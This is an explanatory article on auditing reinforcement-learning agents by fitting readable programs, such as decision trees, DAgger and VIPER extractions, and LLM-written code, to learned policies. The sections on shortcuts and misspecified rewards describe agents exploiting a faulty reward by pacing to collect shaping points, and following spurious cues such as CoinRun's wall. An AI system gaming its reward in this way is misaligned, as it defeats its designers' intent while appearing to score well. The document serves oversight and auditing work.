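# Auditing Agent Behaviour by Extracting Readable Programs from Learned Policies

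## What it means to audit an agent through a program

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a piece of software called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. Most agents store what they learn in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it and record its choices, but for most networks nobody can work out the reasons for those choices from the numbers.

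An auditor can get around this by fitting a second, readable program to the recorded choices. It might be a decision tree, which is a nested set of if-else tests ending in actions, or a short Python script. The network under audit is the *original agent*, which papers often call the oracle, the teacher or the expert. The readable imitation is the *extracted program*. A person who knows the task can judge an if-else test at a glance, so the auditor reads the extracted program and looks for rules that should not be there. Because the program is only an imitation, the auditor then checks whether the original agent follows those rules too.

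### A corridor with a coin

An agent stands on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and a coin lies on square 5. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the agent and the coin. An introductory guide, OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, reserves *observation* for a partial description, since many agents see only part of the state. An *action* is a step left or right. After each action the environment gives the agent a number, the *reward*, which is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. Reaching the coin ends the episode. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. One recorded run of the policy is a *rollout*, and the total reward in the episode is the *return*.

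Many algorithms also discount late rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. The *Q-function* then gives the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy picks there. If the next state is random, the last term is an average over the possible next states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy always steps right. From square 3, stepping right reaches the coin on the second move, so Q(3, right) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping left first delays the coin to the fourth move, so Q(3, left) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The gap of 1.71 measures how much the choice matters in square 3.

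### What a high score leaves open

The policies "step toward the coin" and "step right" make identical moves and earn identical returns as long as the coin lies on square 5, so no number of rollouts with the coin there can tell them apart. If the coin is on square 1, "step toward the coin" still collects it, while "step right" stays at the far wall until time runs out. The return depends only on the actions taken in the states that came up, so two policies that agree on all of those states get the same return, even if one of them fails in other states.

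The problem is common among agents that play Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited the games' memory to produce variants that ought to be easier. In Freeway, for example, the chicken crosses a road where the cars stand still, and in Kangaroo the deadly monkeys and coconuts are gone. About 130 people each practised one of 15 original games and then played a variant of it. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15, while the agents' scores fell on most of them. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

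These drops show that the original high score depended on something the variant removed, but they don't identify what it was. Blüml and colleagues take them as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts, which goes a little too far. A network may do badly on an unfamiliar picture without following any particular wrong rule, and a variant that people find easy may still be unfamiliar to a network.

Importance maps colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but they don't show how the network uses those parts (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially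 the same. Without knowing how a network uses its inputs, an auditor can miss a serious flaw, as happened with a Pong agent that based its moves on its opponent's paddle. A line of a program such as "if the ball is below the paddle, move down" shows both the input and how the program uses it.

### Shortcuts and misspecified rewards

Auditors look for two kinds of flaw, which call for different tests. A *shortcut* is reliance on a cue that correlates with the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. A *misspecified reward* is one that an agent can maximise without doing what the designer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these goal misgeneralisation and goal misspecification, and describes them as two ways a model can come to act against its developers' intentions.

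The standard example of a shortcut is the corridor problem on a larger scale. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future return gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so even the agent's estimates were a poor guide to what its policy would do.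 Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

The reward in CoinRun was correct. The other kind of flaw, a faulty reward, would arise in the corridor if the designer tried to speed up learning by adding 1 point for every step that brings the agent nearer the coin. With no discount, walking straight to the coin from square 3 would then earn 12 points, while pacing between squares 3 and 4 for a hundred steps would earn 50 without ever reaching the coin.

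Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a misspecified reward keeps scoring well on that reward, whereas an agent that relies on a shortcut scores badly once the cue no longer matches the task. Monitoring the score in varied conditions can therefore reveal a shortcut, but it will not reveal the pacing agent's fault, because the score is the only measure available and the agent does well on it. To find that fault, someone has to look at the behaviour and know what the designer intended.

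A low score alone does not establish a shortcut, though. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert companion. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent simply broke down and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the companion for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently and collected negative reward. Only the second failure can be written down as a rule, so it is the kind a readable program might expose.

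The evidence so far suggests that it is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes, including 108 in their main comparison. They found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and that a preference learned in a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. A simple ranking of unfamiliar objects predicted the agents' choices in about 90% of held-out pairs. An agent's choices therefore generally follow a rule, but the rule depends on the details of the training, so an auditor has to examine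 the agent at hand.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine, and it predates the current kind of agent by two decades. In the mid-1990s a project spanning several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story and reopened the data. Neural networks had predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of patient features. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

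Another team member's method learned plain rules but was less accurate. One of its rules was HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The rule was true of the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) added the doctors' guess that people with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Using the pattern to send asthmatics home would have removed the care that produced it.

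Testing the network more thoroughly on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate. A neural network also contains no readable rule about asthma that a doctor could object to. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct for it, such as retraining without the asthmatics. They still refused to use it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home.

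The worry was well founded. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a reader can inspect each contribution separately. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It showed the asthma effect again, along with two others that the original study had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma.

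Two details matter for auditing agents. The rule learner was a separate model trained on the same records, so the network very plausibly contained the bad pattern found in the rules, but this was an inference. The rules had revealed only one of at least three bad patterns, so finding no other bad rules would have been a poor reason to trust the network.

Whether the asthma rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the rule, since asthma patients do survive more often under current treatment. An auditor can find a rule by reading the program, but also needs to know the model's purpose to judge whether the rule should be there.

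### Extracted programs and built-in ones

Extracting rules from networks was already an active field at that time, with methods going back to the late 1980s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented the best-remembered method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN queries a trained network as many times as it needs and grows a small decision tree from the outputs. On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases.

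A readable policy can also be trained directly, without imitating a network. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes both routes. Training a network and then imitating it with a tree or program works, but often yields trees too large to read. Training the readable policy directly gives simpler results, but the training tends to be unstable or to need strong assumptions built in. Some systems mix the two. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) work from named objects and relations from the start. A small network is trained to choose among actions and is then converted into a tree.

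If the program is the agent, a bad rule in the program is a bad rule in the agent. But if the program was extracted from a network that stays in use, every finding about the program is only a hypothesis about the network.

A tree extracted from a network can perform very differently from the network itself. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports scores for networks and for trees of up to 1,024 leaves (end points) extracted from them. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, both averaged 355. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. On one version of Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, possibly because the network had overfitted. That result would please an engineer looking for a good controller, but it should concern an auditor, because the tree apparently lacks whatever held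 the network back.

Rudin goes further, arguing that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original redundant, so any useful simplification is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Worse, a close imitation can rely on entirely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

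The corridor shows how easily this happens with agents. If we record either policy only while the coin is on square 5, every recorded action is "right". The extracted tree will be a single leaf, "go right", even if the agent was chasing the coin. An auditor who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the coin.

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use readable models from the outset instead of trying to explain black boxes. This is good advice where it is possible, but often the network already exists and outperforms the alternatives, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. Unlike a defendant facing a COMPAS score, an auditor with a simulator can also move the coin and run the agent again.

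### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses which terms the program may use, because a rule about the coin can appear only if the coin's position is among them. The auditor then runs the original agent, records its choices and fits the program to them. The next step is to measure fidelity, meaning how closely the program's choices match the original agent's on a stated set of states; if the match is poor, there is little point in reading further. If the match is good, the auditor reads the program and asks whether the task gives any reason for each test in the program. A solver, which is software that reasons mathematically about all the cases a program allows, can add suspicions by searching for counterexamples, which are concrete starting states from which a policy breaks a stated requirement. The auditor checks each suspicion on the original agent with an intervention test, changing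 one thing in the environment and watching whether the behaviour changes as the suspect rule predicts. If it does, the flaw belongs to the agent, and the repair may involve changing the training levels, the reward, or the program itself if it will replace the network. The repaired agent is a new policy and has to go through the same checks.

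## Choosing what the program can refer to and what form it takes

Before fitting a program, the auditor lists the features, or quantities, that the program may use. For the corridor, the agent's square and the coin's square would be enough. An Atari game comes with no such list. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and a decision tree over pixels would consist of tests like "pixel 14,203 is brighter than 90", which nobody could judge as right or wrong. Extraction work therefore usually starts from a shorter input. For example, the Atari Pong tree in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) takes a symbolic summary of the game as input instead of the image.

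The auditor also chooses the program's form. The same behaviour can take one line in one notation and hundreds in another, and a flaw is much easier to spot in the one-line version.

### From pixels to relations

Delfosse and colleagues give a clear example of such a list. They call their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, where "bottleneck" means that everything the agent uses has to pass through a set of named quantities:

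pixels → objects → relations → action

An object detector turns the last few frames into a list of objects. Each has a class such as "ball", its current and previous coordinates, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation. Fixed formulas then compute relations from these, such as the distance between two objects along one axis, or an object's speed. An action selector uses these relations to pick a move. The selector is a small neural network at first and is later replaced by a decision tree made from that network. In Skiing, for instance, the detector supplies the positions of the skier and the left-hand flag, a formula gives the horizontal distance between them, and the tree steers right because that distance is above 15 pixels.

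In these experiments, the object data come from the game's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, which the software package *OCAtari* (2023) translates into a list of objects. OCAtari can also find objects in the picture by their colour and likely position. Reading the memory takes little computation and is almost free of errors, but someone has to work out beforehand what each byte means in each game.

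A physical robot has no such memory, so a trained detector has to identify the objects, and its mistakes end up in the program. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor detector by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors of about 3 pixels to their positions. Agents with a neural action selector still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Errors might affect trees more, since even a small one can push a value across a threshold.

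Trees depend on the relations much more than networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects, neural selectors got noticeably worse in one of nine games, and trees in six. A network can subtract one position from another internally, while an ordinary tree can only compare each input number with a threshold.

### What an unlisted feature hides

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for oxygen, and a bar on the screen shows how much is left. Kohler and colleagues, who call their extraction method INTERPRETER, point out that if the object list omits the oxygen bar, no policy built on that list can respond to it.

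This is a hard limit for an audit. Suppose the original agent dives with a full tank and surfaces with a nearly empty one, while the sharks, divers and submarine are in the same positions. The program receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must output the same action and get at least one of them wrong. More data or a bigger tree won't help. If the agent has a bad habit involving oxygen, such as surfacing when the tank is almost full, the program cannot represent it.

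Worse, the habit may appear in the tree as a rule about a different variable. If the tank happens to run low mostly when the submarine is deep, the rule may refer to depth, and the auditor will investigate depth instead.

*OCAtari* has a switch that removes on-screen displays from the object list, on the grounds that they are distractions a good agent should be able to ignore. An auditor should leave the displays in, because an audit ought to catch an agent that times its moves by the score counter.

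Object detectors can treat the walls in MsPacman as background, even though navigating the maze depends on them. Because the walls never move, a program can use coordinates instead, in tests such as "if x is below 40 and y is above 90, turn left". A tree with enough of these tests might match the agent quite well, but it would need a separate branch for every junction to express a simple habit like always turning left at a junction. Colour matters too, because it distinguishes the ghosts that the player can eat from the dangerous ones. Without it, the agent would seem to chase some ghosts and flee others for no reason.

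Automatic trimming can also remove a feature that the auditor needs. INTERPRETER drops every feature that stays constant, which cut the list for Seaquest from 172 to 54. This is sensible, but if the coin in the corridor is on square 5 in every recording, trimming removes its position. The program can then use the rule "if the agent is left of square 5, go right" but not "if the agent is left of the coin, go right", although both fit the recordings perfectly. The auditor should move the coin before recording, or at least keep a note of what the trimming removed.

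SCoBots largely avoid this problem because the tree can refer to everything the network received. An auditor who inherits a network trained on pixels cannot be sure that a tree extracted from it will be able to do the same.

### Trees that test one feature and trees that test differences

The simplest decision tree compares one feature with one number at each step. Here is a fragment of such a tree for Pong, where the agent moves a paddle up and down to meet a ball and y counts downward from the top of the screen:

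```
if ball.y > 93:
    if player.y <= 93: return "DOWN"
```

An *oblique* tree may combine features within a test. In INTERPRETER, the combinations are differences between two features:

```
if ball.y - player.y > 0:
    return "DOWN"
```

The second fragment is the whole rule, "if the ball is lower than the paddle, move down", while the first covers only the cases where row 93 lies between the ball and the paddle.

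If the ball and the paddle can each be in one of 10 rows, a single-feature tree needs 18 tests to express the whole rule, whereas one oblique test is enough. The single-feature tree cuts the 10-by-10 grid of situations into rectangles, one for each leaf. In the 10 situations where ball and paddle are level, the right answer is to stay put. But any rectangle that contains two of these, such as the one with both in row 3 and the one with both in row 5, also contains the situation with the ball in row 5 and the paddle in row 3, where the right answer is "down". So each of the 10 needs its own leaf. By the same argument, so does each of the 9 situations where the ball is exactly one row lower than the paddle. That makes 19 leaves, which take 18 tests to separate.

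An exact single-feature tree needs 2*n* − 2 tests for *n* rows. Delfosse and colleagues give the range of the Pong paddle as 34 to 190, which is 157 rows, so the tree would need 312 tests. A smaller tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a few large steps, so its mistakes will occur when the ball is close to the paddle's height.

Kohler and colleagues found that no single-feature tree came close to the original agent's score on Atari games, even with many tests, while oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat it in six of eight games. Neither kind of tree succeeded at Tennis.

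Single-feature trees are good at exposing faults tied to a fixed place or value, such as an agent that freezes near the right-hand wall, but they need many lines to express any fault that involves comparing two objects. An oblique tree shows a comparison with the wrong object on a single line. It still needs many lines for anything more complicated, such as the time a ball will take to arrive, which requires dividing a distance by a speed.

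Oblique trees also produce some odd tests. With 54 features there are 1,431 possible differences, and the fitting procedure may use any of them. The Seaquest program that Kohler and colleagues print includes the test `Shark_0.y - Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24`, which subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. This may stand in for something real or be an accident of the recordings, and nobody can tell which by reading it. An auditor could waste a lot of time on tests like this.

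A program can also be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with 50 features and about 1,800 tests per agent. It offers a tally of the features as an audit trail. In this tally, 18% of the tests concern the distance to the nearest target and 9% the distance to the boundary. Such a tally could reveal that a tree uses a feature it should not, but, like an importance map, it doesn't show how the tree uses the feature.

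### Programs in a purpose-built language

Trees like these look at one moment, or at most a moment and the one before. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, or PIRL, designed a small programming language for policies that depend on a longer history. Its `peek` operation fetches one reading from a sensor, and `fold` can add up the recent readings. This is one of their extracted programs, for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced by moving left (0) or right (1):

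```
if (fold(+, h0) - peek(h3, -1)) > 0
then 0 else 1
```

Here h0 is the cart's position and h3 is the speed at which the pole is tipping. An auditor should quickly notice that the program doesn't use the pole's angle. The network may well use the angle, though, since it scored 197.5 out of 200, while the best extracted programs averaged 183.

The language allows far too many programs to search, so the user also supplies a *sketch*, a grammar that restricts their shape. For TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed if-else switches between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard formula that computes a correction from the present error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. The sketch left the constants and the switching conditions open for the search to fill in.

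Verma and colleagues fill in the rest with Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). They first train a neural network to drive and record its laps. The search then tries programs that fit the sketch, tunes their constants and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. This program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The search adds these actions to the data and looks for a better program among those similar to the current one. It repeats this with each new program until the reward stops improving. When either the sketch or the extra laps were left out, 12 hours of searching did not produce a program that could finish the race.

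The resulting acceleration program uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. A wrong target speed would be visible in the program as a single number. A tree would need a great many branches to express a rule like this, because the correction varies smoothly and depends on past readings.

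The program lapped the easier track in 61.6 seconds, against the network's 54.3. It steered much more smoothly, and it completed all four tracks that neither driver had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues reasonably count this in the program's favour, but it is a warning for auditors, who could not learn from the program that the network crashes on new tracks, which was its most serious fault. The program probably lacks this fault because the sketch did not allow the network's jerky steering.

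One experiment by Verma and colleagues comes closer to an audit. They knew which two sensors the program relied on and made both fail at random half the time. On the easier track, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976. This suggests that the network also depends on at least one of those sensors, although blank readings might disrupt any network that had not been trained on them.

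In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) used a different purpose-built language for agents in mazes and miniature Atari games. A typical program checks a square on the map and turns left if the square holds a wall, or goes forward otherwise. The programs imitate short stretches of behaviour, starting with three actions at a time. The researchers collect fragments that recur in many programs into a library, which they treat as evidence of the concepts the agent has learned.

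This test is lenient, because a stretch of moves counted as imitated if any one of up to 100 candidate programs in the maze, or 500 in the games, reproduced it. Many different programs can reproduce three moves, so a recurring fragment may reflect the programming language as much as the agent.

### Logic rules and formulas

The Seaquest tree has separate tests for `Shark_0` and `Shark_2`, because a tree has no way to say "any shark". Logic rules do. In this invented example, S stands for any shark on the screen:

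```
go_up(P)   :- shark(S), close(P, S), below(S, P).
go_down(P) :- shark(S), close(P, S), above(S, P).
```

With logic rules, a fault that applies to a whole class of objects, such as fleeing from divers as if they were sharks, would take one line to express. Kohler and colleagues say their own programs lack this ability, and suggest adding loops over objects of the same type. The drawback of logic rules is that somebody has to define words like "close", and if the agent reacts at the wrong distance, the fault is hidden inside the definition.

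A formula computes a score for each action and picks the highest. These lines are shortened from a Pong policy produced by a system called INSIGHT, which Kohler and colleagues reproduce:

```
t1 = (-0.31*player.x1 - 0.19*player.x2 - ... - 0.95)**2
UP = -1.1*t1 + 0.15*t2 - 0.21*t3 - 0.041*t4
```

The dots stand for about twenty more terms, and t2 to t4 are similar. A formula can express a smooth trade-off compactly, but it spreads every cue over the whole expression. Looking for the largest coefficient doesn't help much either, because in t1 it belongs to the opponent's horizontal position, which never changes in Pong.

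Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate how well they could understand and trust four Pong policies. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Python tree above a logic policy, a list of rules and this formula. The result is plausible, but participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, and the questionnaire measured their opinions, not whether they could find a fault.

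### Python written by a language model

The newest option is to have a large language model write the policy as ordinary Python. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, did this for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They kept a population of ten programs, scored each by its average reward, and had the model rewrite and recombine the better ones. Two lines from the winner, where y is height and vy is vertical speed:

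```
if y > 0.6:
    if vy < -1.0: return 2   # main engine: brake
```

The whole program is 59 lines long and treats high, middle and low altitude separately. It landed successfully in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for a neural network trained by a standard method. Its average reward was lower, though (144 against 214). If the success rates come from the same ten episodes that Guo and colleagues used for scoring, the difference is one landing.

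Later results are stronger. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of each environment. Its programs beat standard model-free reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 tasks. In the program for a StarCraft battle, one rule makes a unit retreat when an enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or 5.7 just after an attack. A fault in a rule like that would be easy to see. The programs did less well at controlling walking robots and at fine manipulation.

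A Python program can still be hard to interpret. Given only recorded data for a simulated running robot, the coding agent wrote a program that fits a regression to the recordings and uses it to choose actions. An auditor can read every line of such a program without learning why the robot moves as it does.

A more basic problem is that all these programs were written to earn reward, not to imitate a particular agent, so reading one reveals nothing about a neural network trained on the same task. The name of a related method, *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), can mislead because its "teacher" is the language model's own knowledge of the task. The best programs averaged 0.728 on 27 control tasks, against 0.656 for a trained network, but they don't show how that network behaves.

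An auditor could instead give a language model recordings of the original agent and ask for a program that reproduces them, but the model might describe how people normally do the task. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a model write controllers for a steel-rolling mill. Over 52 separate searches, it strongly tended to settle on strategies that are conventional in the industry. The model's instructions included background on steel rolling, which may have encouraged this.

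Zheng and colleagues also found that the content of the programs depends on which model proposes them. When they kept the same model running the experiments but had weaker models propose the programs, the average score fell from 0.718 to about 0.64. The first successful change accounted for 69% of a run's improvement on average, which suggests that much of the strategy comes from the model's prior knowledge. That knowledge helps in writing a good controller, but the interesting behaviour in an audit is the part that no sensible person would have written.

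### Richer features and the auditor's expectations

A human auditor brings expectations too, through the feature list. Adding a well-chosen relation can replace hundreds of tests with one and greatly improve the match with the original agent, but it also makes some explanations easier to express than others. Suppose the list for Pong includes the distance from the paddle to the ball, but not to the opponent. The opponent follows the ball, so the two distances are nearly the same. If the agent actually responds to the opponent's position, a tree fitted to it will wrongly show it responding to the ball, and will still match the agent's choices very well.

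Delfosse and colleagues let experts delete whatever they considered unimportant to a game. The experts removed colour values in all nine games and the opponent in Pong. Removing the opponent was a sound repair, because the agent then learned to play without the opponent's position. In an audit of an existing network, the same deletion would have hidden the flaw. The experts' choices didn't always help performance. In Boxing, where they removed the record of earlier positions among other things, the guided agent scored 69 and the unguided one 97.

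As a precaution, the auditor can apply each relation to every pair of objects, including those that should not matter, and accept a longer, messier program at first. The auditor can then delete a suspicious feature and fit the program again. If the match gets clearly worse, that feature carried information that the remaining features could not replace. If the match stays the same, the recordings are not enough to distinguish the feature from the cue that replaced it, and the auditor will have to change the game to find out which one the agent uses.

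## Extracting the program by imitation

Once the auditor has a feature list and a program form, the obvious way to fit the program is to run the original agent, record each state with the action the agent took, and fit a decision tree to these pairs. Researchers call this *behaviour cloning*. It reduces the task to ordinary classification, predicting the action from the feature values.

Most of the methods below fit their trees with CART, a standard procedure that builds a tree from the top down. CART tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It never revises an earlier test, so a better tree of the same size may exist.

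### Why copying recorded choices fails

A classifier does well when its inputs resemble the cases it was trained on. A policy's inputs can easily stop resembling its training cases, because its actions determine which states come next. One wrong move can take the program to a state the original agent never reaches. The recordings contain nothing similar, so another wrong move becomes likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a copy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over a run of T steps can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a copy that stayed on the expert's route would make 0.1 mistakes per run. But if one slip makes every later action wrong too, a slip on the first step means 100 wrong actions,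 a slip on the second means 99, and so on down to 1. Multiplying each by 0.001 and adding them up gives about 5 mistakes per run, fifty times as many.

The same thing happened in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart round a track that floats in space, and a simple controller copied the steering. The copy kept falling off, and more laps of data didn't help, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and rarely included a recovery from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against one because no recording included an example of getting away.

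The auditor's main worry here is mistaking a flaw in the tree for a flaw in the expert, rather than the tree playing badly. A tree gives an action for every state, including states the recordings never covered, where the action depends on where CART happened to put its thresholds. An auditor who read "if touching an obstacle, keep walking" in the Mario copy might report a flaw that the expert never had.

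### Asking the original agent again

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works like this:

1. Let the original agent play, record its states and actions, and fit a program to them.
2. Run the program and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the original agent what it would have done in each of those states, and ignore what the program did.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new program.
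5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the program that does best in a final check.

In Mario, the early programs got stuck against obstacles. The expert's answers for those positions were added to the data, and later programs learned to get free. In the kart game, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert make some of the moves during data collection. This helped slightly in Mario, possibly because the early programs otherwise filled the dataset with near-identical records of Mario stuck in one spot.

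DAgger has a better guarantee than copying. The performance gap between the learned program and the expert grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can usually recover within a few steps, u is small. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

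Step 3 is tedious with a human expert but quick with a network. The networks that Kohler and colleagues timed took about half a millisecond per choice. However, the auditor needs a copy of the network and a simulator to run the program in. An auditor who has only log files is limited to behaviour cloning.

DAgger has two gaps that matter for an audit. The first is that it records only the most likely action, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, even when the agent chooses at random with set probabilities for each action. A driving agent that brakes 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time is recorded as always braking, which omits the acceleration an auditor would most want to know about. Fitting the tree to the action probabilities instead would preserve that information.

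DAgger's other gap is that it adds only states the program can reach. It will never move the coin in the corridor, so the auditor still has to vary the starting conditions.

### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the original agent as equally bad. In Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is flying away from it, but a tree fitted by DAgger will still use some of its tests to match those moves. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced VIPER, which uses the original agent's Q-function to concentrate on the states where a mistake would greatly reduce future reward.

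Let V(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent chooses the action there. If the program takes action a instead, the expected loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). The paper proves that the sum of these losses over the states the program visits equals the difference between the agent's return and the program's. Ideally, the tree would therefore minimise this sum.

CART cannot easily do this, because it only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, while the loss depends on which wrong action the program takes. VIPER therefore assumes the worst and gives each state a single weight:

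w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

The weight is how much return the agent would lose by taking the worst available action once and then following its policy. For square 3 of the corridor, it is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If all actions lead to the same return, the weight is zero.

DAgger with these weights is called Q-DAgger, and its guarantee no longer contains the factor u. VIPER is the version for decision trees, which don't meet the guarantee's mathematical conditions, so it is a heuristic. In each round, the latest tree plays a number of games, the original agent supplies its action for every state, and the new state-action pairs join the pool. VIPER then draws a fresh dataset from the pool, picking each pair with probability proportional to its weight, so a state with weight 80 is 40 times as likely to be drawn as one with weight 2. CART fits the next tree to this resampled data.

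After the last round, VIPER returns the tree with the highest reward of all those it trained, according to *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019). That suits someone who wants a good controller. An auditor should instead choose the tree that matches the original agent most closely, because a tree can earn a higher reward by lacking one of the agent's faults.

### One refit by hand

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a landing spacecraft can either brake or coast. Its height is the only feature, and the pool holds ten records from four different heights.

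| Height | Times recorded | Agent's choice | Q(brake) | Q(coast) | Weight | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4 | brake | 84 | 82 | 2 | 8% |
| 20 m | 3 | coast | 84 | 86 | 2 | 6% |
| 10 m | 2 | coast | 85 | 88 | 3 | 6% |
| 1 m | 1 | brake | 90 | 10 | 80 | 80% |

The last column is the number of records times the weight, divided by the total, which happens to be 100. For 30 m, this is 4 × 2 = 8.

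If the tree may contain only one test, CART without the weights puts it between 20 and 30 metres, which gives the rule "above 25 m, brake; otherwise coast". This rule matches nine of the ten records, but it gets the record at 1 m wrong, where coasting causes a crash.

With the weights, the record at 1 m makes up about 80% of the data. CART now puts the test between 1 and 10 metres: "below 5.5 m, brake; otherwise coast". This rule matches only six of the ten records. It is wrong on all four at 30 m, but each of those mistakes loses only 2 points. Over the whole pool, the weighted tree loses 8 points and the unweighted tree loses 80. The VIPER paper proves that this kind of reversal can be far more extreme.

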